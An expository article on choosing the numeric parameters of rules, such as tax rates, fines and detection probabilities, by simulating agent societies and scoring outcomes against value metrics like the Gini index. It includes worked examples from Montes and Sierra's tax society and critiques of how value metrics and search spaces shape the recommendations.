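# Tuning norm parameters to human values with simulated societies

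## What the method does and where it came from

Many rules contain numbers. A tax code sets rates, a parking regulation sets a fine, and an inspection plan in effect sets the chance of catching a cheat. The people who write such rules usually have an aim, such as equality or safety, but the aim alone doesn't determine which numbers to use. Value-guided norm synthesis is a method from computer science for choosing them. A designer builds a simulated society, runs it with many settings of the numbers, scores how well the outcomes serve the chosen value, and keeps the highest-scoring setting. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) introduced the method in this form. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) states it more fully and gives its philosophical grounding.

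### The terms and the problem

The method belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, which are collections of agents (programs, robots, sometimes people) that act in a shared environment and affect one another. An agent-based simulation is a computer model of such a system. Each simulated agent has attributes, such as its wealth, and a behaviour model, which is the rule it uses to choose what to do. At every step the agents act, and the computer works out the society's next state, a full description of the society at that moment. A path is the sequence of states in one run. Chance usually plays a part, so two runs from the same start can end differently.

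In this literature, "norm" can mean a convention, which is a habit that spreads among agents without anyone ordering it, or a prescription, which is an obligation, prohibition or permission that a designer or authority imposes. Only prescriptions matter here. Some leave agents no choice, because a software platform can disable the forbidden action. Agents can break the others, so detection and punishment matter for those.

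A norm parameter is an adjustable value in a norm, and it need not be a number. Montes and Sierra give as examples the fine for illegal parking and a yes-or-no entry for whether a television viewer is under age. A normative system is a set of norms with every parameter fixed, so two tax codes with the same rules but different rates are two normative systems from one family.

A value is an abstract standard such as equality or fairness. Montes and Sierra borrow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account, in which values hold across situations but turn into different concrete goals in each. For example, equality means redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting chores evenly at home. The method can work only with the concrete goal, which the designer writes as a value metric, a function that takes a state and returns a number from −1 (the state strongly opposes the value) to +1 (it strongly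 promotes it).

The alignment of a normative system N with a value v is the score that its outcomes get on average:

Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v(last state of a path under N) ]

Here f_v is the value metric and E stands for the expected value, the average over all the paths the society might take, weighted by how likely each one is. In practice the designer runs the simulation many times and averages the scores. The problem is then

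N* = argmax Algn(N, V)

where N ranges over the whole family of normative systems and V is the set of values of interest. If V has several members, a further function merges their scores into one. "Argmax" picks out the setting that gives the highest score, as opposed to the score itself. Suppose that fines of 10, 50 and 90 per cent lead to average scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Then N* is the system with the 50 per cent fine.

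Montes and Sierra divide the work into four steps:

1. Describe the states. The designer lists the variables that completely specify the society at a given moment. In the tax society, the model of 200 taxpayers and evaders that serves as the standard example, these are each agent's wealth and wealth group.
2. Write the norms with their parameters, the range that each parameter may take, and any constraint that ties several together. These ranges make up the space to search.
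3. Write the value metric for each value of interest.
4. Choose an optimisation algorithm and search for the setting with the highest alignment.

Only the last step is automatic. Before it, the designer decides what the simulation records, which rules can be adjusted and what the value means, and no search can repair a bad decision on any of these. None of the four steps covers how the agents make decisions, although the simulation cannot run without some assumption about it. Montes and Sierra say that the norms and the agents' decision-making together determine each move from state to state, but they leave the decision-making to whoever builds the model.

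### Why regulate from outside

A more direct way to get agents to respect a value is to build it into their reasoning. Researchers have tried this, but it requires complete access to the agents' inner workings, which the host of a platform may not have. In a marketplace where traders send their own software to bid, for example, the host cannot rewrite the traders' programs but can set the market's rules and the penalties for breaking them.

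Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish strategies, which are part of the agents' internal decision-making, from norms, which the designer imposes and the agents cannot change. They say the measure of alignment applies to any kind of agent because it does not depend on how agents make decisions.

That is true of the definition but less true of the calculation, because computing an alignment requires simulating particular agents. Outside regulation is attractive when a designer cannot look inside the real agents, but this also makes the simulation harder to get right. The designer must guess how the agents will behave, and the recommended numbers depend on that guess.

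### From traffic laws to tuned numbers

The idea of governing artificial agents by law is older than the concern with moral values. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, were thinking of a project to put about a hundred mobile robots in a planned building at Stanford, where members of the department would program them individually. No single programmer could expect to control all the robots, or would want to reprogram them all whenever one joined or left. If the robots had to negotiate every encounter as it arose, they might be overwhelmed. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed a law that designers fix in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if each robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a traffic controller or any negotiation.

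Some laws do this job much better than others. For a grid with n rows and n columns, Shoham and Tennenholtz first considered a law that makes all robots snake through every cell in a fixed cycle. It prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby cell. A second law, for robots that can detect their neighbours, lays a coarse network of one-way roads over the grid and lets robots plan near-optimal routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote both laws by hand and proved that deriving useful laws automatically is in general NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

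Montes and Sierra classify their method as off-line design, in which the designer sets the rules before the system starts. In on-line design, the rules change while the system runs, for instance because a program detects conflicts and revises the rules. Montes and Sierra grant that off-line design cannot successfully regulate systems that agents enter and leave at will. This limit is in tension with the case for outside regulation, since platforms that admit other people's agents often let them come and go freely.

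*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) introduced moral values to this line of work. An authority must pick the best subset from a list of candidate norms. Some norms exclude one another, some are interchangeable, some are general versions of others, and each has a cost that counts against a budget. The authority also gives each norm a support rate between −1 and 1 for each value. The value score of a subset is the sum of its norms' support rates, weighted by how highly society ranks each value. Standard linear programming software then finds the best permitted subset, which took less than five minutes on an ordinary computer even for hard cases with 5,000 norms.

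Their example is an airport border. One norm lets all passengers cross freely, and the others require passengers to register a passport or fill in a form. Free crossing gets +1 for freedom of movement and −1 for safety; the other norms get the reverse. If society ranks free movement above safety, the formula gives free crossing a positive score and each of the other norms an equally large negative one, so the best choice should be free crossing alone. Serramia and colleagues instead report that the best choice is free crossing combined with a form for either locals or visitors. That combination scores highest only if the −1 rates count as zeros. The slip is harmless in a toy example, but it illustrates how directly the recommendation depends on the rates someone enters.

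Two years later, the same group dropped the rates. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), the decision maker states only whether a norm promotes a value. The group argues that the exact degree of promotion is hard to determine, and that turning qualitative judgements into numbers invites error and bias.

Meanwhile, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) had set out to calculate how far a norm supports a value, which earlier work took as given. Their paper, *Value alignment*, dates from 2019. They defined a value as a preference between states, expressed as a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse a new state is than the old one. A norm changes what follows from an action. For example, under a 20 per cent tax, a worker's money grows on payday by 80 per cent of the salary instead of all of it. The norm's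 alignment with a value is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths that can occur under the norm, which they estimated from a random sample of paths.

They first tried the measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players always gains more by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax on larger gains only. They also defined "equality" in four ways, ranging from a strict definition to one that amounted to personal gain. The ranking of the norms changed with both the definition and the agents' behaviour. When one player always cooperated and the other acted at random, the graduated tax ranked first under the strict definition but last under the personal-gain definition, as measured from the cooperator's side. When both players acted at random, no norm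 ranked above the others under any definition.

Sierra and colleagues left open the question of which subset of a given set of norms has the best alignment. Montes and Sierra instead start with a fixed family of norms and search for the parameter settings that give the best alignment.

### Stated support and measured consequences

Montes and Sierra call the selection approach implicitly deontological, after the ethical theories that judge acts by duties and rules, and their own consequentialist, after the theories that judge by results. The second label fits, but the first is doubtful, because Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, describe their approach as "inherently utilitarian", and utilitarianism is a consequentialist theory. The real difference is that the selection approach relies on somebody to state the link between norm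 and value, while Montes and Sierra measure it by simulation.

The 2023 paper gives the most developed formulation, which starts from how praiseworthy people think it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy to omit it. An obligation supports a value by half the difference between those two judgements, a prohibition by the same amount with the sign reversed, and a permission by some fraction of the obligation's amount. Serramia and colleagues took the judgements from the European Values Study, a large recurring survey. Permitting adoption by same-sex couples scored 0.56 for Sweden, 0.07 for the Czech Republic and −0.62 for Albania, so the method recommends permission in the first two countries and prohibition in the third. These figures summarise respondents' opinions and don't measure how children or parents fare under either law.

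Stated support is enough for some purposes. It requires no model of behaviour, so errors in such a model cannot affect it. It can handle thousands of norms and register objections to an act itself, regardless of the consequences. But it is poorly suited to choosing numbers, because the authority would have to state a separate support rate for every possible size of a fine without knowing how much good each size does. Scores also add up norm by norm, even though the effect of one norm can depend on another. A fine has no effect if the chance of detection is zero, so no single support rate for the fine can be right at every level of detection.

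Simulation handles both difficulties because it can run all the norms at once and at any setting, but its results depend on the model. The procedure also still relies on human judgement, since someone has to write the value metric, and that person's interpretation of equality or fairness replaces the support rates used before.

Scoring only the final state also has an ethical drawback. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that such a score "does not worry about how it got there". A metric of final equality would rate two tax codes the same if they left the same distribution of wealth, even if one used gradual transfers and the other caused years of destitution before a single large confiscation.

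Montes and Sierra allow a designer to score the whole path, provided that the designer also decides how to combine the scores of the states along it, for example by taking their average or minimum. The original definition by Sierra and colleagues covered every step, and Barez and Torr (2023) kept that feature when they restated it in *Measuring Value Alignment*.

The reply is a good one, but it does not rescue every path score. Under the strict reading of equality in the prisoner's dilemma, the preference for a step is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. Write g₀, g₁, …, gₙ for the inequality at each state and add up the steps:

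(g₀ − g₁) + (g₁ − g₂) + … + (gₙ₋₁ − gₙ) = g₀ − gₙ

The changes in the middle of the path cancel, so the score depends only on the two ends. Scores built on changes also give 0 to any state that never changes, whether it is good or bad. Barez and Torr use the example of a self-driving car whose state is safe, unsafe or accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, because nothing changes, while driving fast when safe scores about −0.22. By the same formula, a car that stayed in the accident state forever would also score 0.

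Averaging the scores of the states themselves, or taking the worst of them, avoids both problems. Either would distinguish the two tax codes if the metric measured destitution. But such a score depends only on what the states contain. It reflects the wrong done when the authority fines an innocent agent only if the designer has included wrongful fines in the state and given them weight in the metric.

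## Rules written as adjustable numbers

The designer words each norm and sets the range of each parameter before any simulation runs, and the search can try only the normative systems that these choices allow. Similarly, a value metric can score only what the state records.

### From a rule to a search space

Suppose the fine for illegal parking can be anything from 0 to 200 euros. Each amount is one version of the rule, so the possible versions form a line. If the designer adds a second parameter, such as the chance that a warden checks the street, the versions fill a rectangle. Each further parameter adds another dimension.

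Parameters come in several types. A continuous parameter, such as a fine, can take any value in its range. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) gives the example of a minimum voting age, which is a whole number. A categorical parameter is a choice from a list, such as whether a tax falls on wealth, income or spending. EMA Workbench, software for exploring policy models, uses the same types. Users declare each parameter as real, integer or categorical, and give two bounds for a number or a list of options for a category. The type affects how a program can search, because there are intermediate values between fines of 50 and 70 but none between taxing wealth and taxing income.

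Montes and Sierra's example of a yes-or-no parameter, whether a television viewer is under age, is a poor one because it describes the viewer and the designer cannot set it. A better example is whether a rule applies at all, since this lets the search choose which rules to use. Ten optional rules give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and Serramia and colleagues solve this kind of selection problem with support rates.

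Some parameters also depend on one another. If a law divides a fund among five groups, the shares must add up to 1, so the designer can choose only four of them freely. Montes and Sierra let the designer decide how to divide the regulations into norms, but they advise keeping parameters that share a constraint in one norm. This helps when a designer switches off one norm at a time to measure its effect. Suppose the shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and the first share has a norm to itself. Resetting that norm to a neutral 20 per cent would leave a fifth of the fund unallocated. If all five shares belong to one norm, the designer resets them together and they still add up to 1.

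### The tax society

The tax society has 200 agents. Each starts with a random amount of wealth, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. At each step the computer ranks the agents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5). The agents pay part of their wealth into a common fund, the fund grows by 5 per cent, and all of it goes back to the agents. Ten agents are evaders, who try to skip payment at every step but receive payouts like everyone else. The other 190 always pay. Montes and Sierra call this split between evaders and payers arbitrary.

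Four norms with twelve parameters govern each step:

| Norm | Parameters | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Five rates, one per wealth group: the fraction of current wealth that each member pays | 0 to 1 each |
| Redistribution | Five shares, one per wealth group: the fraction of the fund that the group receives and splits equally among its members | 0 to 1 each, adding up to 1 |
| Detection | The probability of catching an evader at any step | 0 to 1/2 |
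| Punishment | The fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0 to 1 |

No agent can go into debt. If a payment would exceed an agent's wealth, the agent pays everything it has and no more.

Even if the designer allowed only multiples of 10 per cent, the twelve numbers would define about 10.6 billion possible normative systems. That total is the product of 161,051 combinations of collection rates, 1,001 ways to divide the fund, 6 detection probabilities and 11 fines. A computer testing a thousand systems per second would need about four months to test them all.

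### One step by hand

A society of five agents, one per group, is small enough to calculate by hand. In this example, the agents hold 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, roughly the group averages at the start of the full simulation, and all of them comply. The rates and shares below are those that Montes and Sierra's search produced for equality.

| Wealth group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
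| Wealth at the start | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 250 |
| Collection rate | 20% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 27% | |
| Tax paid | 2.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 24.3 | 72.5 |
| Wealth after tax | 8.0 | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 177.5 |
| Share of the fund | 20% | 22% | 19% | 26% | 13% | 100% |
| Payout | 15.2 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Wealth at the end | 23.2 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 253.6 |

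The fund collects 72.5, which grows by 5% to about 76.1 before the payouts. The gap between the richest and the poorest agent falls from 80 to about 52. How much this reduction counts depends on the value metric.

The parameters are misleading if read one at a time. The richest agent faces a lower rate than the next richest, but it also gets back half as much from the fund, so it loses 14.4 over the step while the next richest loses only 4.7.

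Suppose the agent with 90 is an evader and escapes detection. The fund takes in 48.2 and grows to 50.6. The evader still receives 13 per cent of it and ends with 96.6, while the poorest agent ends with 18.1 instead of 23.2.

If the authority catches the evader, the evader pays the evaded tax plus "the additional fraction given by *fine*", but Montes and Sierra don't specify what it is a fraction of. With a fine of 0.5, the evader pays 36.5 and ends the step with 65.1 if the fine is half of the evaded tax. If it is half of the evader's wealth, the evader pays 69.3 and ends with 36.7.

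The two readings also differ in what the bounds permit. If the fine is a fraction of the tax, an evader's average payment per step is at most

catch × (1 + fine) × tax ≤ 1/2 × 2 × tax = tax

so no setting in the family makes evasion cost more on average than paying. If the fine is a fraction of wealth, some settings do. With a detection probability of 1/2 and a fine of 0.5, the evader in the example would pay 34.7 on average, against a tax of 24.3. The evaders in this model evade whatever it costs, but the difference would matter for agents that weighed the costs.

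### What the designer has settled before the search

The norms tax wealth, although Montes and Sierra introduce them by analogy with income tax. Someone with savings of 90 and an income of 5 would pay 1.35 under a 27 per cent income tax, but at the same rate pays 24.3 in the tax society and faces a similar bill at every later step. A recommended rate from this model is therefore no guide to an income tax rate.

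The fund grows at a fixed 5 per cent while money in private hands earns nothing, so the society gets richer the more it taxes. The bounds also allow the tax to take everything an agent has. If all five tax rates are 1 and each group receives a fifth of the fund, all compliant agents have equal wealth after one step, and total wealth has grown. The agents do not work for their wealth, so they cannot respond to higher taxes by working less.

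Montes and Sierra cap the probability of detection at 1/2 to reflect how hard it is for tax authorities to catch evaders. The cap is crude because a real authority would have to pay for more inspections, while in the model any detection rate up to 1/2 is free and any higher rate is impossible.

Montes and Sierra also assume that the authority applies the rules perfectly. Evaders can escape, but the authority never accuses an innocent agent, collects every fine immediately, and returns the whole fund to the agents. Because wrongful fines cannot occur in this model, no value metric could count them against a normative system.

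*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) reused the four norms, including the cap of 1/2 and the 5 per cent growth, to study how to serve several values. When the two studies agree, this may partly reflect their shared design.

### Rules outside the family

OpenFisca, software for writing tax and benefit law as code, distinguishes parametric reforms, which change the numbers in the legislation, from structural reforms, which change how the law calculates a tax or benefit. The search over a family of normative systems can recommend only parametric reforms, unless the designer has built alternative rules into the family.

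The tax society's twelve parameters cannot express some tax rules. The sample in OpenFisca's *legislation parameters* guide stores a tax scale as a list of brackets, each with a rate and a threshold, and a reform can change either. The tax society has adjustable rates but no adjustable thresholds, because each group is always a fifth of the population. A group's rate also applies to all of a member's wealth, which creates a jump at the boundary between groups. Under the rates in the worked example, an agent with 59.9 in group 3 keeps 44.3 after tax, while an agent with 60.1 in group 4 keeps only 39.1. Group 4's payout in that example is about 5.3 larger than group 3's, which happens to cancel the difference. Many real tax scales avoid the jump by applying a higher rate only to the amount above the threshold, but no setting of the twelve parameters does this. The parameters also cannot withhold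 the payout from a caught evader, since payouts depend only on the wealth group.

"Optimal" therefore means best within the family. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) see the same weakness in most traditional simulation studies of policy. Modellers typically decide by hand how to parametrise the policy, which leaves the design "constrained by the imagination of the researcher".

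An experiment with human players suggests that the restriction can exclude a better rule. For *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a payback rule divides it among the players. Koster and colleagues wrote a family of payback rules with two parameters. One sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution versus the contributions of others. The other sets how much contributions count as absolute amounts versus fractions of the coins each player received.

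They then held a tournament between rules from the family, in which neural networks trained to imitate human players voted. The winning rule paid players in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Next, they trained another neural network to design a payback rule outside the family. This rule was broadly similar, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Neither parameter can create such a threshold, because payouts in the family rise smoothly with contributions. After playing under both rules, 951 people voted for the network's rule and 793 for the family's best. The margin was modest, and the network's rule had no reliable lead when starting coins were most unequal. Still, the result shows that the best setting in a sensible family may not be the best rule available.

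Montes says a major limitation of the parametric method is that adding a regulation means rerunning the whole procedure. One response, offered in the thesis, is a language that makes rules easier to add. Each rule has the form "if a condition holds, then a consequence follows" and carries a priority. A new rule with a higher priority overrides older ones in a conflict, so a user can add it without rewriting the rest. The user still has to think of the rule, but a program then works out the likely outcomes for the user to judge.

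Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, automate that part as well by searching over lists of instructions in ordinary English instead of lists of numbers. A language model proposes changes to a list, a simulation scores the result, and the cycle repeats up to 30 times. The simulated agents, which also run on a language model, gather materials for two building projects, and the score rises with output and survival and falls with conflict. The search found a rule that agents should deposit their materials before doing anything else. The final list scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6, while a list that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332. English allows a wider range of rules than numbers do, but agents may interpret an English instruction in several ways, which they can't do with a collection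 rate of 27 per cent.

A wide search can also settle on a number that suits only the conditions of the search. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used the same kind of search on a game in which six agents can each put up to 10 tokens into a pool. The pool multiplies the tokens by 1.5 and divides them equally. The search produced a rule to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less. In 30 runs across three environments, agents that wrote their own rules by discussion and vote never proposed spending tokens to punish, though one of their rules set a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. In the pool game, the searched rules scored 0.472 and the agents' own rules scored 0.376.

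Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that six contributions of 10 tokens returned only 7.5 to each agent. The rules found by the search still required 10 tokens and now scored 0.477, below the agents' own rules (0.536) and no rules (0.513). A rule that tied the contribution to the multiplier could have avoided the loss, but the search had used only one multiplier, so such a rule had no advantage.

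## Choosing the measure of a value

With the same rules and the same agents, a different value metric can lead the search to different tax rates.

### Turning a word into a number

Montes and Sierra leave the choice of the concrete goal that represents a value entirely to the designer. They use goals because anyone can check whether a state meets a goal, which is impossible with an abstract value. The simulated agents have no part in the choice, and the people who would live under the rules have one only if the designer consults them.

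Montes and Sierra keep every score between −1 and +1, with 0 for a neutral state, to make scores on different values easier to compare. For a designer who cares about only one value, the zero point and the length of the scale make no difference, because halving every score or subtracting 0.1 from each leaves the same normative system ranked first.

Stretching the scale of a measure unevenly can change which norms come out as best aligned, because alignment is an average over many paths. Suppose one tax code always leads to a score of 0.5, while another leads to 0.1 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. If the designer squares every score, the three outcomes keep their order, but the averages become 0.25 and 0.325, so the second tax code now has the higher average. The designer therefore has to decide how much better one state is than another,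 as well as which is better.

### Equality and fairness in the tax society

Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, a standard statistic for inequality of wealth or income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 n² x̄)

Here xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average wealth. The double sum adds up the gaps in wealth between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and it approaches 1 when one agent in a large society owns everything. The value metric flips and stretches it to fit the required range:

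equality = 1 − 2G

The five agents from the worked example start with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Four pairs are 20 apart, three are 40 apart, two are 60 apart and one is 80 apart. These differences add up to 400, or 800 with each pair counted twice, so the Gini index is G = 800 / (2 × 25 × 50) = 0.32 and the equality score is 0.36. After one step under the tax rules, the agents have 23.2, 38.0, 51.5, 65.3 and 75.6. The Gini index falls to 0.21 and the equality score rises to 0.58.

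The starting score is positive even though the richest agent has nine times as much as the poorest. This is because the formula puts the neutral point at a Gini index of 0.5, a choice that the idea of equality does not require.

The formula also doesn't account for who is rich, so the score stays the same if an honest agent and an evader swap fortunes. This matters in the tax society, where the rules that Montes and Sierra's search found for equality produced a very narrow spread of wealth with most of the evaders at the top. The same rules score below zero for fairness. The equality score also doesn't depend on total wealth, so it would not change if every agent lost half of its money.

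Montes and Sierra define fairness as the punishment of evaders, and measure it by where the evaders end up:

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

The score is +1 if all ten evaders finish among the poorest 40 agents and −1 if none do. The metric uses poverty as a proxy for punishment and does not record whether the authority caught anyone, so an evader who was never caught can still count as punished.

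In the five-agent society, the evader that started with 90 ended the step with 65.1 after a fine of half the evaded tax. It had about 10 less than if it had paid, but it was still the second richest of the five, so the fairness score was −1. If the evader is instead the agent with 10, and the authority never catches it, it ends with 24.8, more than the 23.2 it would have had by paying. It is still the poorest agent, so the fairness score is +1.

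A metric closer to the stated aim would compare each evader's wealth with what it would have had if it had paid. This requires a second simulation run in which the evader complies, which is more work but possible. The new metric would also remove another oddity of the current one. The poorest fifth contains 40 agents, but there are only ten evaders, so even a perfect fairness score leaves 30 honest agents at the bottom, and that score stays the same however little they have.

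Both metrics range from −1 to +1, but their units differ. When one evader drops into the poorest fifth, fairness rises by 0.2. For equality to rise by 0.2, the Gini index has to fall by 0.1, which is nearly the whole effect of the tax step above. A designer who adds the two scores, or looks for a balance between them, treats those two changes as equally good.

### Two measures of equality that disagree

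Even equality alone can be measured in several ways, and the Gini index is one of them. The tax rules above collect from everyone and pay out to everyone. A simpler rule takes 16 from the richest agent, lets the fund grow by 5 per cent as usual, and gives the resulting 16.8 to the poorest. Both kinds of rule use the same twelve parameters. The simpler one taxes the top group at 17.8 per cent and everyone else at zero, and gives the whole fund to the bottom group.

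| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 0.320 |
| Broad rule | 23.2 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 0.208 |
| Targeted rule | 26.8 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 74 | 0.214 |

The broad rule does slightly better on the Gini index, but the targeted rule is better for the poorest agent by 3.6, or about 16 per cent. The gap between the richest and poorest agents is also smaller under the targeted rule, at 47.2 compared with 52.4.

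The Gini index favours the broad rule because it counts every pair of agents. The broad rule brings the three agents in the middle closer together, while the targeted rule leaves them where they were. Whether that should count is a moral question. Someone who objects to any large difference in wealth has a reason to use the Gini index. Someone who objects mainly to people being left far behind would do better with a metric such as

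2 × (wealth of the poorest ÷ average wealth) − 1

which also stays between −1 and +1. It gives the broad rule −0.09 and the targeted rule 0.07, so the two rules even fall on opposite sides of neutral. A search using this metric would prefer the targeted rule, and a search using the Gini index would prefer the broad one, although both designers could truthfully say that they were optimising for equality.

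### When to take the score

A score for the last state depends on when the simulation stops. Here are the same two rules after a second step, with the same rates and shares:

| | Broad rule, step 1 | Targeted rule, step 1 | Broad rule, step 2 | Targeted rule, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.208 | 0.214 | 0.126 | 0.159 |
| Wealth of the poorest agent | 23.2 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 30.0 |

After two steps, the broad rule scores better on both measures. The targeted rule gives its second payout to the agent with 26.8, which then has 40.6. The agent with 30 has received nothing and is now the poorest.

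The designer can instead score the whole path by its average or its minimum. For the poorest agent's wealth over these two steps, the broad rule scores higher on the last state (33.8 to 30.0) and is barely ahead on the average (28.5 to 28.4), while the targeted rule scores higher on the minimum (26.8 to 23.2).

The best option depends on the value. If a tax code will stay in force for decades, the early years are a small part of that time, so the last state is a reasonable summary, provided the society has settled down by then. If nobody should ever fall into destitution, the minimum is the natural choice. In either case, the length of the run becomes part of what the value means. Montes and Sierra's runs last ten steps, a number that does not follow from the concept of equality.

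### Whose judgement counts

Montes and Sierra's metric works like a single outside judge, who looks at the whole society and gives it a score. The earlier definition by Sierra and colleagues starts from each agent's own preferences between states, and Barez and Torr combine these by taking their average:

group preference = (1/n) × (sum of each agent's preference for the new state over the old)

The result of this more democratic-sounding approach depends on what the agents care about. If each of the five agents cares only about its own wealth, their gains under the broad rule are 13.2, 8.0, 1.5, −4.7 and −14.4, which add up to 3.6. Under the targeted rule, they add up to 0.8. Each total equals the growth of the fund, which is 5 per cent of the tax collected, because all other gains and losses cancel out. A search using this average would therefore raise taxes as high as possible and ignore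 who received the money.

If the agents report only whether they gained or lost, the average changes again. The broad rule scores 0.2 because three agents gain and two lose, and the targeted rule scores 0 because one gains and one loses. If every agent cared about the Gini index of the whole society, all five would report the same number, and their average would match the outside judge's verdict.

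Barez and Torr acknowledge that the result can depend strongly on how preferences are combined, for instance on whether the designer gives priority to the worst-off agents or takes a plain average. In a simulation, the designer also writes the agents' preferences, so averaging them represents real people only if the preferences come from real people.

### Several indicators for several groups

Another approach keeps the judgements separate. In *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega model a community of farmers who draw water from the same river. Two factions of policy-makers want different rules, and each has its own indicator of success.

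The first faction values productivity and wealth. It lets farmers irrigate with few restrictions and expand their farms, and it measures success by how much money farmers have on average. Perello-Moragues and Noriega note that it could have used the total farmed area instead. The second faction values conservation and fairness. It limits how much water farmers can take, forbids expansion and decides whose turn it is to irrigate by how much money each farmer has. It measures success by comparing the river's flow with a threshold from environmental studies.

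Perello-Moragues and Noriega simulated 30 years under each policy, with half of the farmers focused on production and half on the environment. Average money rose faster under the first policy, but the river's flow varied more with the seasons and repeatedly fell below the threshold. Money varied less between farmers under the second policy. This smaller variation arguably matters for fairness, which the second faction says it values, but the faction's indicator covers only the river.

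The farmers also have private measures of success, which affect what they do. A farmer focused on production is happy or unhappy depending on money and on getting enough water. If unhappy and short of money, such a farmer ignores the water limits with some probability. Farmers focused on the environment always obey the limits, and when they are unhappy but have enough money, they take only half of the water they need. In the tax society, the designer can change the value metric without changing the agents' behaviour, but the farmers' measures of success are also part of the behaviour model. A mistake about them would therefore distort the simulated outcomes as well as the scores.

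Perello-Moragues and Noriega propose that factions use the simulation to negotiate, rather than assuming that anyone can convert money and river flow into a common unit. This avoids hiding a political choice in a formula, but it also means that a search has no single best setting to find. Each faction can use the simulation to see how much a proposal would worsen the other's indicator, but the factions still have to agree on a policy.

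### What people are able to do

These indicators all measure what people have or what happens to them. The capability approach, a framework from the study of human development, focuses instead on what people are really able to do, such as find adequate shelter or take a job. Aguilera's *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts* (2025) outlines a project to build simulations based on this approach and judge legal norms by their effect on capabilities.

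A capability measure can show differences that a wealth statistic misses. If two people each have wealth of 50, the Gini index for the pair is 0, which means perfect equality. But if one of them cannot take a job because no employer will hire someone without a fixed address, the two are unequal on a capability measure. The measure also distinguishes a person who cannot work from one who could but chooses not to, even if they have the same income.

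To calculate such a measure, the simulation must track what each agent could have done at each moment, as well as what it did. Aguilera plans to give each agent a set of possible and impossible actions that depends on the agent's resources and on personal, social and environmental circumstances. This kind of measure could not be calculated for the tax society, because its agents have no options.

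Aguilera's framework was still under development, with a case study on health inequity planned. The outline gives no formula for a capability score, but a simple one would be 2 × (share of agents who have the capability) − 1, by analogy with the fairness metric. Someone would still have to decide which capabilities belong on the list, how much shelter is adequate, and whether a gain in one capability can make up for a loss in another.

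### Learning the metric from choices

If any definition that a designer writes is open to dispute, perhaps a program could infer the metric from people's own judgements. A common way to do this starts with pairs. People compare two options, and the program looks for scores that explain their answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, connects the two:

P(a preferred to b) = e^A(a) / (e^A(a) + e^A(b))

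Here A is the unknown metric. If option a scores 2 and option b scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose option a about 73 per cent of the time. The program, usually a neural network, adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded answers as closely as possible.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied this to real decisions. They used a survey in which 388 train travellers in Switzerland each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The program simultaneously learned a metric for each of three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort) and a set of weights for how much each group of travellers cared about each value.

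The model matched 80.7 per cent of the choices with one set of weights for everybody, and 84.5 per cent with three groups. About 262 travellers fell into a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 into one that cared mostly about time, and 38 into one that cared mostly about cost. The groups make some sense given information that the program did not use in training. In the time group, 23 per cent of travellers were on business, compared with 9 per cent overall. In the cost group, 16 per cent were going shopping, compared with 8 per cent overall.

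The three metrics also agreed perfectly with the comparisons used to train them, but the network was only recovering definitions that the researchers had written. The travellers never said which route was more comfortable or efficient. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose the three values themselves and generated the comparisons by rule. They counted a faster route as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with fewer changes and shorter intervals as more comfortable.

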